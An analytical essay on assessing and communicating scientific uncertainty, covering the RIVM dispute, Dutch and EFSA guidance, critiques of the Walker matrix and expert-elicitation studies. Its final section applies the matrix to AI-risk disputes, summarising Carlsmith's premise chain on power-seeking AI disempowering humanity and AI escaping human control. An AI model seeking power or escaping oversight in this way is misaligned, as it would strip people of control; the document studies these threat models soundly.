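De Kwaadsteniet's complaint was narrower than the headline, according to Petersen's *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (2006). He said the figures in RIVM's yearly report on the environment looked more exact than they were. Many came from models that nobody had compared rigorously with observations, mostly because no observations were detailed enough. He thought the speed, clarity and internal consistency of models had led the institute to trust them too much.

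RIVM suspended him and replied that it spent a significant part of its environmental research budget on observations and had not deliberately left out uncertainties. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, called models "condensed knowledge" and argued that without them nobody could connect a source of pollution with its effects. Both men had a point, since measuring nitrate in a village well doesn't show which farm it came from, and an unchecked model may identify the wrong one.

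The affair reached parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute's integrity and gave it extra money for monitoring. In return, the institute agreed to have more regular external reviews and to communicate uncertainty better.

In March, members of six parties proposed that the yearly figures come with an independent auditor's statement or a public letter from RIVM's supervisory committee, covering the research methods, model testing and margins of error. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, Pronk wondered whether the committee would count as independent but did not oppose the idea. A Green member warned that second opinions would bring more uncertainty into politics and that parliament would still have to decide. A Socialist member said a court had ordered RIVM to take de Kwaadsteniet back, and the institute had offered him a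 new post on condition that he kept silent.

In April Pronk told parliament in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (1999), that RIVM would carry out its supervisory committee's recommendations and appoint a confidential adviser for staff. He promised to press for margins of error in the yearly report. Outside experts reviewed the main models that year, and in October RIVM held a forum on how scientists and officials communicate about uncertainty.

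### From checklist to tool catalogue

In 2001 RIVM commissioned Utrecht University to develop guidance with the institute's own staff and foreign specialists. Jeroen van der Sluijs led the work, and Jerome Ravetz, one of the inventors of NUSAP, took part. Janssen, Petersen and colleagues, in *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties*, describe how the team showed a long draft questionnaire to RIVM employees that November. The employees found it thorough, but many thought it too comprehensive to apply easily in every case. They wanted something shorter, with specific hints. The team therefore kept the long version and put shorter ones in front of it:

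- **The mini-checklist** covers six topics briefly. Project leaders use it most.
- **The quickscan** asks more detailed questions on the same topics and adds hints about what to do with the answers.
- **The detailed guidance** is the long questionnaire, for people with the time and the mandate to go further.
- **The tool catalogue** describes methods such as sensitivity analysis, NUSAP and expert elicitation, with their strengths, pitfalls and costs.

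The first three appeared in 2003 and the catalogue in 2004. Analysts can use them to plan a study, carry it out or review it.

In *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions*, Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues (2008) applied the six topics to particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. Regulators measure it by size, with PM10 covering particles up to 10 micrometres across and PM2.5 those up to 2.5.

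| Topic | What the user considers | Particulate matter |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Other views of the problem, links to other problems, the study's role in policy | The culprit may be PM2.5, PM10, traffic particles such as diesel soot, or mainly poverty |
| Stakeholders | Who they are, what they disagree about, whether to involve them | A European clean-air programme held over 100 stakeholder meetings |
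| Indicators | Whether they fit the problem, what the alternatives are, who supports them | Particle size is an imperfect guide to toxicity |
| Knowledge base | How good the answer must be and what stands in the way | Nobody knows the mechanism, and most of the few long-term studies are American |
| Relevant uncertainties | Which matter most, of what kind, and how to assess them | Eight key sources, which the team placed in the matrix |
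| Reporting | Who the audience is and whether the main messages are robust | Reports should state what scientists do not know about the mechanism |

The choice of indicator matters because, if traffic particles cause most of the harm, cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations would lower PM2.5 but might hardly improve anyone's health.

*Leidraad voor Omgaan met Onzekerheden* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2014), the Dutch second edition, describes how a user works through the guidance. Each topic in the mini-checklist is a statement about the study, for instance that the team can justify its indicators and has considered alternatives. The user marks it as largely, partly or hardly true, then decides whether to look further and gives a reason either way. If she continues, she goes to the quickscan question on that topic, and from there perhaps to the detailed guidance or the catalogue.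 The web version of the first edition also produced a list of priorities and a report of the session. The requirement to give a reason for stopping is probably one of the most useful features, because a reviewer can challenge that reason later.

Some of the hints concern the analysts' own conduct. According to one, researchers may be tempted to make their results sound more certain than they are when important stakeholders think a problem is minor. Another is to look beyond the large scientific camps to individuals at the edge of the mainstream, who often take their case to the public and the media. An analyst who followed this advice might find an outside critic but still miss a colleague like de Kwaadsteniet, who had objected internally for years.

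Janssen and colleagues also list features of a problem that call for different responses:

| Feature | Main suggestions |
|---|---|
| People disagree about policy goals | Include their views when framing the problem and choosing indicators, and examine value-laden uncertainties |
| People disagree about what knowledge is needed | Discuss the knowledge they put forward, justify the approach, get an external review |
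| Much is at stake | Let stakeholders see behind the scenes, and recruit a broad advisory panel |
| Nobody understands the system well | Use knowledge from outside science where possible, and say what the gaps mean for the conclusions |
| An estimate is close to a legal limit | Work out what the uncertainty means for meeting the limit |

To illustrate the last row, suppose the limit is 40 and the error in the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. If the estimate is 39, there is about a 37% chance that the true value is over the limit. If the estimate is 25, the chance is negligible, so the same error hardly matters.

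The first two rows separate disputes about goals from disputes about knowledge, which few of the other schemes do. But the analysts have to judge for themselves which kind of dispute they face, and a team that sees its critics as ill-informed could easily record a dispute about goals as one about knowledge.

### The two extra columns

For the fifth topic, the guidance contains an extended version of the Walker matrix. It gives expert judgement and data their own rows and adds two columns. The first is for grading the knowledge base behind an item as weak, fair or strong, and a pedigree analysis can help with this. The second is for grading how value-laden the analysts' choices are, and an analysis of assumptions can help there. Both columns use minus, zero and plus signs, but a plus is reassuring in the first and a warning in the second.

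Janssen and colleagues give a reason for each addition. A claim with weak backing is very uncertain, whatever its error bar. If a choice is highly value-laden, analysts need to check whether a different choice would change the conclusions, and may have to present several points of view.

In the particulate study, Dutch experts ranked three uncertainties as the most important. Van der Sluijs and colleagues then placed them in the matrix by their own judgement. In the row for model structure, the entries were:

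| Uncertainty | Level | Nature | Knowledge base | Value-ladenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which particles or other causes do the harm | Scenario and recognised ignorance | Epistemic | Weak | High |
| How much exposure raises mortality | Statistical and scenario | Epistemic | Fair | Medium |
| How the risk differs between groups, such as ages | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic and variability | Weak | Low |

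The knowledge-base column adds little here. Van der Sluijs and colleagues placed four uncertainties under recognised ignorance in this row, and the same four have a weak knowledge base. This is unsurprising, since analysts usually recognise their ignorance because the evidence is poor. The column would be more useful for an uncertainty that looks statistical but rests on a guess, such as the volatile content of imported paint.

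The column for value-ladenness is more useful. Scientists don't know which particles do the harm or how the risk differs between groups, but only the first uncertainty is rated highly value-laden. An official who sees this would have a reason to ask for results under several assumptions about which particles are harmful, but she still wouldn't know which values were involved or who held them.

Once an uncertainty is in the matrix, the user can look up suitable methods in the catalogue. Its entry on expert elicitation links the choice of probability distribution to pedigree scores, so that experts don't specify more than they know. PBL suggests a uniform distribution if a number's strength is below 0.3, a triangular one between 0.3 and 0.7, and a normal or other suitable distribution above 0.7.

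The cut-off points are rather arbitrary. In the paint study, the volatile content of imported paint had a strength of 0.28 and the thinner used by industry 0.31, so they would get distributions of different shapes. For a range of width R, the standard deviation is R/√12 for a uniform distribution and R/√24 for a symmetrical triangular one. A difference of 0.03 in strength can therefore make the standard deviation about 41% larger.

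PBL's advice on disagreement is better. When experts give different distributions, it recommends running the model separately for each expert, which avoids hiding their disagreement in an average. If the gap is large, it also recommends investigating where and why they differ.

### Whether staff used it

A long checklist is easy to ignore, so the agency took several steps to get people to use it. Van der Sluijs and colleagues report that senior managers ordered and endorsed the guidance, and made it mandatory as part of quality assurance. The agency also trained its staff and set up a support unit to advise projects, the two measures that Van der Sluijs and colleagues stress most. They describe a cultural change that the agency managed deliberately from 2003 to 2005.

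By 2008 projects were increasingly using the guidance, but not all used it fully, although it was compulsory. Van der Sluijs and colleagues say that attitudes had changed and that the agency's reports communicated uncertainty better. They give no figures, and cite a study led by Arjan Wardekker, who later co-wrote the guidance's second edition. In 2006, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues had already written in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* that assessors at RIVM were applying the guidance regularly.

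Petersen, Cath and colleagues were more reserved three years later in *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (2011), published eight years after the guidance. They combined the views of insiders and outsiders and looked at two projects, on sustainable development and urban development. They concluded that the agency had "unwittingly" begun to move from a technocratic style of advice towards post-normal science. It had become visibly more open to other ways of working, but the change was still at an early stage and involved several paradoxes.

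It seems safe to conclude that people used the guidance and that it influenced how some of them worked. It is much less clear how much it improved the reports, because most of the favourable accounts come from the people who developed it. Outsiders could test this by scoring the explanations of uncertainty in reports from before and after 2003, with the dates hidden. Even a clear improvement might be partly due to the external reviews, the extra money or the pressure from parliament.

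The guidance was also only a partial response to de Kwaadsteniet, who wanted his institute to test its models against more observations. Analysts can complete the whole checklist and describe their doubts well without taking any measurements. The extra money for monitoring addressed his complaint more directly.

PBL's *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication* (2013), the English second edition, merged the mini-checklist, the quickscan and its hints into one document. The detailed guidance and the tool catalogue remain part of the set, alongside newer guides to communicating uncertainty and showing it on maps. On its website, PBL presents the second edition as the result of "a decade of fruitful use". The guidance is still available, but this doesn't show how many projects use it today.

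### The European Food Safety Authority's different approach

EFSA, which advises the European Union on food risks, published its own guidance in January 2018. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines uncertainty analysis as identifying the limits of knowledge and evaluating what they mean for the conclusions. The Dutch agency wanted its analysts to sort uncertainties and question how the problem was framed, while EFSA puts more weight on how all the uncertainties together affect the answer.

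Sahlin and Troffaes's *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty* describes the four steps in the 2016 draft. Assessors identify the sources of uncertainty, assess them individually, assess their combined effect on the result, and work out how much each contributes. They don't have to quantify every source, but they should quantify the total uncertainty, by calculation or expert judgement. The decision-maker is responsible for deciding what to do about that uncertainty. The draft's toolbox includes NUSAP as a qualitative supplement.

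Sometimes nobody can assess the effect of an uncertainty. Assessors must then report that their conclusion depends on an assumption about it, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. Suppose a panel calculates a 5% chance that children exceed a safe intake, assuming that a study of rats applies to them. In general,

P(excess) = P(A) × P(excess | A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(excess | not A),

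where A is the assumption. If the panel thinks A is 80% likely but has no idea what happens otherwise, the overall chance lies between 0.8 × 5% = 4% and 4% + 20% = 24%. If it can't put a probability on A either, it has to report the 5% together with its condition.

An official can use an overall range more easily than a matrix with forty entries, but the range is less helpful for understanding a dispute, since two panels may reach the same range for different reasons. The fourth step partly makes up for this, because the panels could compare their lists of the sources they thought contributed most. Neither the range nor the lists would show whether the panels had framed the problem differently.

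The guidance met objections before it was final. A public consultation on the first draft in 2015 brought 288 comments from 33 parties, and EFSA's panels then tried out a revised version for a year. Lofstedt and Bouder (2017), in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, drew partly on 51 interviews with policymakers and regulators in Europe. They accept that regulators should generally communicate more uncertainty, and think that the British agriculture ministry would have lost less trust if it had done so over mad cow disease. But they raise several worries:

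- Officials and the public may lose confidence in a scientific judgement when they see how uncertain it is, even if the conclusion is sound.
- Critics may use the uncertainties to argue for precaution instead of policy based on evidence of risk.
- Studies of whether openness increases trust have mixed results, and some found the opposite.
- The work takes resources that an agency could spend on something else.

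Sahlin and Troffaes reply that analysing uncertainty is different from publicising it. An assessor can describe the uncertainty fully to the decision-maker, and the two can then consider how to explain it to the public. Sahlin and Troffaes call the worry about precaution valid, but no reason to withhold the uncertainty from a decision-maker. This is a good answer to the first two objections, but it doesn't address the cost. Also, when an agency publishes its scientific opinions, the decision-maker and the public will often read the same document.

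Lofstedt and Bouder also want evidence that such procedures work. Sahlin and Troffaes welcome this, but ask whether case studies are necessary when there are already good logical arguments for a procedure. Logical arguments can establish that a calculation is consistent, but not that busy panels will carry it out well or that officials will understand the result. EFSA's trial could test how well panels carry it out. Testing whether officials understand the result would mean giving them the same assessment with and without the uncertainty analysis and comparing their decisions. The Dutch agency could have tested its matrix in the same way.

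## Criticisms of the matrix and how consistently experts apply it

Comparing two completed Walker matrices requires assuming that the people who filled them in meant the same things by the headings. Norton and colleagues doubted this in a 2006 critique in *Integrated Assessment*, the journal that had published the matrix. It appeared with a reply from six of the matrix's seven authors. By then one of the six, Martin Krayer von Krauss, had tried the matrix on experts, with mixed results.

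### Four objections and the authors' answers

One objection was that the level scale does not distinguish how sure people are from whether they are right, as the Cumbrian forecast illustrated. Norton and colleagues also found "statistical uncertainty" too coarse a category. Analysts can express how credible a value is through simple bounds, grades of possibility, histograms or full probability distributions, which contain different information. For instance, a distribution fitted to eight measured floods may look just like one fitted to eighty, although it deserves much less trust.

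Krayer von Krauss and colleagues addressed the more general complaint that the levels were imprecise, but did not directly answer the point about confidence. They explained that they had deliberately kept the definitions broad so that each discipline could keep its own shades of meaning. That is a reasonable aim for a common vocabulary, but it means that one analyst may rate her own confidence while another rates how much anybody knows.

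Norton and colleagues also warned that a list of separate uncertainties can lead readers to assume that their effects add up. In the dike example, a rougher river bed raised the water level by about 0.6 m and a larger flow by about 0.7 m. A dike with 1 m to spare would withstand either increase alone but not both together.

Errors can also cancel out. Depth in that example depends on roughness multiplied by flow. If the gauge reads every flow 10% too low, the hydrologist will calibrate a roughness about 11% too high, and the depths she predicts from that gauge's readings will still be correct. The matrix would list one error under inputs and the other under parameters, although together they don't change the predicted depths.

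Krayer von Krauss and colleagues agreed that uncertainties can amplify or dampen each other and that analysts need to study how they combine. But they said the matrix was meant for identifying and communicating uncertainties, and that calculating their combined effect, judging the quality of the knowledge and working out what they mean for a decision were separate tasks.

Norton and colleagues objected that the matrix doesn't tie its categories to methods, arguing that an analyst who has classified an uncertainty needs some way of following up its implications, "however crude". Krayer von Krauss and colleagues gave much the same answer as before, pointing to the Dutch agency's guidance, which combines the matrix with a set of methods. This is a good defence of the matrix as the agency used it, but a weaker one of the 2003 paper, which had set out to improve how people manage uncertainty when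 they make decisions.

The objection about decision-makers is harder to answer. Norton and colleagues complained that the matrix takes the modeller's point of view and so leaves out choices made before and after the modelling. Before anyone runs a model, somebody has to turn a goal into something measurable. A council that wants its town to be "safe", for example, could ask for the 1-in-1,000 water level, the expected number of deaths or the expected damage. Afterwards, somebody has to combine different people's preferences about the results.

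Krayer von Krauss and colleagues replied that turning a goal into data and a model involves an assumption, which belongs under uncertainty about model structure. They did not discuss how to combine preferences. Their answer isn't very convincing, because a better model of the river won't help if the council should have asked about deaths. A hydrologist who sees an entry under model structure will probably look for a fault in her equations. The assumption would fit better under context, which covers the choice of question.

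Norton and colleagues thought the matrix neglected extrapolation, which means using a model outside the conditions it was calibrated for. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues answered that extrapolation could count as scenario uncertainty about the model structure, the inputs, the parameters and therefore the outcomes. If so, two analysts with the same doubt could enter it in different rows, and a reader might think they disagreed.

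### The missing shared definitions

In their reply, Krayer von Krauss and colleagues concede that their broad definitions make the matrix difficult to apply consistently, at least in the short term. Experts on genetically modified crops had given very different answers when asked about uncertainty. Without precise, shared definitions, it was hard to tell whether the experts really disagreed or had just understood the categories differently. Asking them to justify their answers would help to some extent.

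Inconsistent classification matters little when an analyst uses the matrix as a checklist, because an uncertainty placed in the wrong cell has still been noticed. It matters much more in a dispute. Suppose one expert classes a question as variability and another classes it as missing knowledge. The first may think more research is pointless while the second wants to fund it, which would be a real disagreement. Or both may expect research to help a little but draw the line between the two categories in different places. The matrix would contain the same two entries in either case.

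Clearer writing might not be enough to fix this. Norton and colleagues point out that each discipline has its own deeply embedded meanings for words such as "uncertainty" and "ignorance". Even people who work with the matrix define its terms differently. In his thesis, Krayer von Krauss counts inherent limits to knowing, such as those of indeterminate systems, as epistemic uncertainty. Gillund, who later applied the same matrix, groups systems too complex for science ever to understand fully with variability instead. The two would therefore place the same indeterminate system in opposite columns.

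### Seven experts on herbicide-tolerant canola

The answers that prompted the concession came from interviews in the spring of 2003. In *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004) asked seven experts to review a US Department of Agriculture risk assessment of a genetically modified canola (edible rapeseed) that survives the herbicide glufosinate.

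The worry was that weeds might inherit the crop's herbicide tolerance. Seeds lost at harvest can sprout among the next crop, as plants that farmers call volunteers, and canola can also cross with wild relatives to produce hybrids. The department concluded that the canola would not harm farming, mainly because farmers could kill volunteers and hybrids with other herbicides or machinery.

Four of the experts were researchers at Canada's agriculture department and one worked at a Danish national laboratory. Another was a public-affairs director who had worked for the crop's developer, and the last withheld his or her affiliation. They did not fill in a matrix themselves, because the interviewers feared that so many new concepts would confuse or intimidate them. The interviewers instead built the concepts into five tasks:

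1. Check a diagram of the causes that could lead from the crop to a weed problem, and say what was missing or superfluous.
2. Identify the assumptions behind the department's conclusion.
3. Score the evidence on the four pedigree criteria.
4. Name possible surprises and areas where knowledge was very limited.
5. Rate the level of uncertainty about each part of the diagram and how sensitive the conclusion was to it, and say whether the uncertainty came mainly from variability or from lack of knowledge.

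For most of the interview, the experts had to answer as if they were assessing the crop when regulators first approved it, between 1996 and 1998. The pedigree scores gave the following strengths:

| Evidence on | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing volunteers by other means | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Killing hybrids by other means | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Whether the crop can cross with wild relatives | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 |
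| Seed production and dormancy of volunteers | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Seed production and dormancy of hybrids | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Fitness of volunteers | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Fitness of hybrids | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1 |

The averages are sensible, because in each pair the evidence on hybrids is weaker than the evidence on volunteers, and several experts said so. One explained that hybrids were rare, so researchers had few to study. The department had stated as fact that hybrids would be less fertile and would not persist, but another expert mentioned data suggesting that first-generation hybrids are only 50% to 60% as fertile as normal and that fertility recovers to 90% in later generations.

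The ranges are so wide that the averages show little of what individual experts thought. For the fitness of hybrids, the strengths range from the equivalent of 4 points out of 16 to the full 16. Some of this may be real disagreement about the science. But one expert remarked that specialists do not agree on what a plant's fitness is or how to measure it, so the experts may have been scoring evidence about different things. They were also judging the general state of knowledge several years earlier, rather than a fixed set of studies, and may have remembered it differently.

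The ratings for level may also have depended more on the expert than on the canola. The scale ran from 0 for perfect knowledge to 1 for total ignorance, with the matrix's three levels marked in between. Each expert gave fairly similar ratings to everything, with some consistently choosing the low end and most the middle. Krayer von Krauss suggests that the experts may have had different perspectives on uncertainty, or may have anchored, staying close to the first number they gave.

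The experts also rated the overall conclusion as less uncertain than many of its parts. These ratings can be consistent, because if other herbicides reliably kill the hybrids, it matters much less how fertile the hybrids are.

### The poker chips

To test whether the experts understood the questions, Krayer von Krauss gave five of them 100 poker chips each. There wasn't enough time to include the other two. He asked them to divide the chips among the parts of the diagram to show how much they would invest to eliminate the uncertainty about each. He then compared the chips with the influence of that uncertainty, which he calculated from the expert's earlier ratings as

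I = √(L × S),

where L is the level and S the sensitivity of the conclusion. If an expert had rated two parts at a level of 0.5, with sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.2, their influence would be about 0.63 and 0.32. She should then put roughly twice as many chips on the first, provided that research could reduce both uncertainties.

The experts generally put more chips on parts where they thought the main problem was lack of knowledge. This suggests that they understood the distinction between lack of knowledge and variability at least roughly, or that they saw no point in researching something they had just called variable. Otherwise, where they put their chips had little to do with their ratings.

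The experts may have misunderstood the questions, but Krayer von Krauss notes that they may also have favoured their own research areas or projects likely to give a good return. The test can't separate these explanations, because it compares two kinds of answer that an expert might reasonably base on different considerations.

The interviews were much more successful at finding things that the risk assessment had left out. Experts raised three:

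- Farmers were increasingly finding plants that tolerated more than one herbicide, because pollen from other modified varieties had contaminated seed lots.
- A related canola that tolerates glyphosate could create a larger problem. Farmers commonly spray glyphosate before sowing in spring, and would have to add another herbicide to kill the surviving plants.
- Some countries restricted trade in modified crops, so growers might lose exports.

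Seed contamination came up while the experts were checking the diagram, and the other two when the interviewers asked about indirect effects and surprises. None of the three depended on classifying uncertainties by level or nature. A list of locations and some open questions might therefore have produced most of the benefit, although nobody interviewed a comparison group without the matrix.

### Agreement on variability and lack of knowledge

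The experts' answers about nature allow a more direct check of consistency, since Krayer von Krauss reports how many gave each answer. He did not calculate how often they agreed, so the percentages below are not his. For each part of the diagram, they show the share of all possible pairs of experts who gave the same answer:

| Part of the diagram | Mainly variability | Mainly lack of knowledge | Pairs that agree |
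|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes to include | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Which parameters to include | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| How farmers manage weeds and crops | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| Crossing with wild relatives | 2 | 5 | 52% |
| Seed production and dormancy | 4 | 2 | 47% |
| Fitness | 2 | 5 | 52% |
| Effect of other weed control | 3 | 2 | 40% |

The formula is

agreement = [v(v − 1) + k(k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)],

where v experts chose variability, k chose lack of knowledge and n is the total. The average over the seven parts is about 53%. Some agreement would occur by chance. Of the 44 answers, 25 were for variability and 19 for lack of knowledge, so two answers drawn at random with those frequencies would match in (25/44)² + (19/44)² ≈ 51% of cases.

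Cohen's kappa and its relatives express agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Here

κ = (0.528 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509) ≈ 0.04.

If six out of seven experts had agreed on every part, the average agreement would have been 71%.

The sample is tiny, so even a kappa this low is uncertain evidence against the distinction. If every expert had tossed a coin, the average agreement would typically have varied by about 5 percentage points between studies. The true agreement could therefore be somewhat better or worse than chance. The experts also had to choose either variability or missing knowledge as the main source of each uncertainty, whereas the matrix lets an analyst mark both. Two experts who saw nearly equal shares of each could easily have chosen opposite answers despite largely agreeing.

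Agreement doesn't show that people used a category as its authors intended. Six of the seven experts said that uncertainty about how farmers manage weeds was mainly variability, which makes sense because farmers differ. But five of six said the same about which parameters to include in the diagram. That choice would normally count as a matter of knowledge or judgement, not as something that varies like the weather. They may have meant that different things matter in different fields, or they may have misunderstood the question in the same way.

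### A second attempt with fuller definitions

If vague categories caused the inconsistency, better descriptions should reduce it. In 2005 Krayer von Krauss interviewed five academic researchers about transgene silencing, in which a gene inserted into a plant stops working. He replaced the single scale for level with scores from 0 to 5 and described each score in words.

A score of 1 meant statistical uncertainty, 2 or 3 meant scenario uncertainty, and 4 or 5 meant recognised ignorance. The choice between 2 and 3 depended on whether scientists could rank the possible values or only list them, as in the later numbered levels.

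The answers still varied widely. For small interfering RNA, a molecule involved in gene silencing, one of the five researchers chose 0, meaning that scientists know exactly what the value will be. Three chose 1, and one chose 4, which means recognised ignorance. The average was 1.4, so the published table describes the uncertainty as statistical, despite the one answer of recognised ignorance. One researcher averaged about 3 over the whole diagram, while the other four averaged between 1.4 and 1.8.

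The descriptions may nevertheless have been useful for level. The scores are ranks, but if they are treated as measurements, about 45% of their variation came from differences between the nine parts of the diagram, and the rest came from researchers scoring the same part differently. Krayer von Krauss did not make this calculation either, but it suggests that the researchers agreed moderately well about which parts were more uncertain. For example, they all gave high scores to interactions between DNA molecules and fairly low scores to DNA methylation, a chemical change that can switch genes off. The canola results don't include the individual ratings, so nobody can use them to check whether the new descriptions caused the agreement.

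Agreement on nature was no better in the new study than in the old one. Pairs of researchers agreed in about 51% of cases, against 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about −0.02. The researchers split three to two on eight of the thirteen items. Krayer von Krauss had concentrated on describing the levels, so these figures provide little evidence about whether more detailed definitions of the two natures would improve agreement.

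He also repeated the poker-chip test. The researchers tended to put more chips on influential uncertainties that they attributed to lack of knowledge, but otherwise he again found little consistency. He concludes in one chapter that the new descriptions had no significant effect on consistency but sees a slight improvement in another, and a test with five people can't rule out either reading.

### Twelve scientists on DNA vaccines for fish

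The next application concerned DNA vaccines for farmed fish. These vaccines consist of DNA that the fish's cells use to make a viral protein. For *Do uncertainty analyses reveal uncertainties?*, Gillund, Kjølberg and colleagues (2008) interviewed Norwegian scientists about what happens to this DNA after injection, how the fish's immune system responds, and what might follow if the DNA escaped into the environment.

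Gillund reports that the twelve scientists identified uncertainty in every part of the diagram they were shown. They attributed most of it to gaps in knowledge that more research or better methods would fill. Only a few attributed some of it, mainly the uncertainty about escape into the environment, to the variability and complexity of nature.

These scientists seem to have agreed much more about the nature of the uncertainty than those in the crop studies did. Some of that agreement may be real, since DNA vaccines were new and there was still a lot to learn. But Gillund gives two other explanations. Many of the scientists were unfamiliar with the terms, and either did not quite understand them or understood them differently. Scientists also usually assume that research reduces uncertainty, although they can't know in advance whether it will, so they could have given the same answer out of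 professional habit.

Many of the scientists said they had gained new insights from the interview and had thought about the limits of knowledge in their field. These self-reports are modest evidence that the matrix encourages reflection, but not that two scientists who use the same label mean the same thing.

Krayer von Krauss and Janssen (2005), in *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts*, had already found that practising experts considered many of the matrix's concepts unfamiliar and perhaps controversial. ("W&H" stands for Walker and Harremoës, the first two names on the matrix paper.) The unfavourable findings are more credible because Krayer von Krauss co-authored both the matrix and the vaccine study, and so had reason to hope the matrix would work.

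### Telling disagreement from misunderstanding

The studies changed Krayer von Krauss's mind about what a typology can achieve. He had expected people with good enough definitions to describe an uncertainty in the same way. By the end of his thesis he called this view "rather naive" and argued that uncertainty analysis should instead reveal people's different perspectives. He also saw an advantage in ambiguous words, because people then have to discuss what they mean.

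This defence is reasonable if the people concerned have that discussion. In these studies the researchers interviewed each expert separately, so the experts never learned that they had used a word differently from one another. Gillund later thought that follow-up interviews and workshops would have helped, and that she could have given examples from related technologies and pressed the scientists harder for their reasons. But she also thought that too much explanation might steer them towards particular answers.

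Practice cases could reduce that risk, because they need not mention the disputed subject. Before classifying anything about canola, for instance, each expert could classify the next toss of a fair coin, the bias of an untested coin, and the weight of the next baby born in a hospital. Experts who disagree about these cases are probably using the categories differently, and need to sort that out first. If they agree about the practice cases but not about canola, their disagreement is more likely to concern canola itself.

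A proper test of reliability would also need people who know the matrix well. The matrix was intended for trained analysts, such as those at the Dutch agency, but the experts in these studies encountered it in a single interview. Two trained analysts could independently classify the same written list of uncertainties, giving a reason for each answer, and repeat the exercise a month later. If an analyst often disagrees with her own earlier answers, her disagreements with a colleague are weak evidence of a real difference between their views.

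## Classifying uncertainty when there is no agreed model

Practice cases can show whether two people mean the same thing by "parameter". They help less when the two have no model in common, because a parameter in one person's model may not appear in the other's at all. This suggests an argument that the Walker matrix can't do much for disputes about AI risk:

1. The location of an uncertainty is the part of a model where it arises.
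2. Experts on AI risk share no model.
3. They therefore can't agree where an uncertainty sits.
4. All they can record is that they draw the boundary of the problem differently or believe in different causes, so most of their disputes end up under "context" or "model structure".

If this is right, all anyone would learn from the experts' completed matrices is that they disagree.

### What counts as a model

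The claim about location is close to what Walker and colleagues say, since they identify locations by the logic of the model and expect the description to vary between models. Dropping location wouldn't avoid the problem, because level and nature also depend on a model. For example, including snow in the model changed how much of the river's flow counted as variability.

A box-and-arrow diagram counts as a model, and Walker and colleagues let its lines represent anything from facts to beliefs. Even the idea that risk combines probability and consequence counts as a conceptual model. By this standard, anyone who can explain how AI might cause a disaster has a model. Two people who don't share a model can draw one up to classify their uncertainties, as the interviewers did in the canola study. Neither has to believe the diagram, but it must have a place for each of their doubts.

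The last step of the argument has a different weakness, because context and model structure overlap. Walker and colleagues define context as the boundary of the system, but they also list the system boundary under model structure, along with equations and the definitions of variables. Suppose one expert counts terrorists' use of AI as "AI risk" and another counts only AI that escapes human control. This difference could go in either row. Under model structure, it would share a cell with real disagreements about causes, so an entry there is useful only if it names the disputed cause or word.

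### How far the experts' models differ

There is good evidence that experts start from different models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two worldviews: AI as an uncontrollable agent and AI as a controllable tool. Experts who had never heard of terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal) were also less worried. The paper suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse could also be true, since people who see little danger have less reason to read about it. An expert's model may therefore lack a cause because the expert rejected it or never considered it. Drawing a diagram together is an easy way to find out which.

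Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, argue in quite different ways. LeCun reaches his conclusion that people can manage the risks by three separate routes. In one, he argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy makes a single nested argument. He thinks that guaranteeing permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

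Yet Koçak and colleagues also found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about questions such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from its failures. Both arguments bear on these questions, so the two men could draw a common diagram, though neither has. The comparison is limited because language models did the matching and had to supply premises that speakers left unstated. About three quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection depended on at least one such premise.

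The question of recovery also shows that the third step of the argument is partly right. Yampolskiy treats the lack of a second chance as a fixed fact, so a doubt about it would concern the structure of his argument. In a model with a step called "people fail to correct the problem", the same doubt would concern a parameter. Experts can't agree on the doubt's location until they choose a diagram, but agreeing should be fairly easy after that.

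### Carlsmith's chain of premises

AI risk researchers have already written down some models. An early one comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He broke the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
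| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

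The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%. The figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the chain is still a good example of a simple model that a critic can fill in. In the matrix, the probabilities are parameters, the list of premises is the structure, and the choices of 2070 and power-seeking are part of the context. The last premise is partly a value judgement, although it enters the calculation as a probability like the others.

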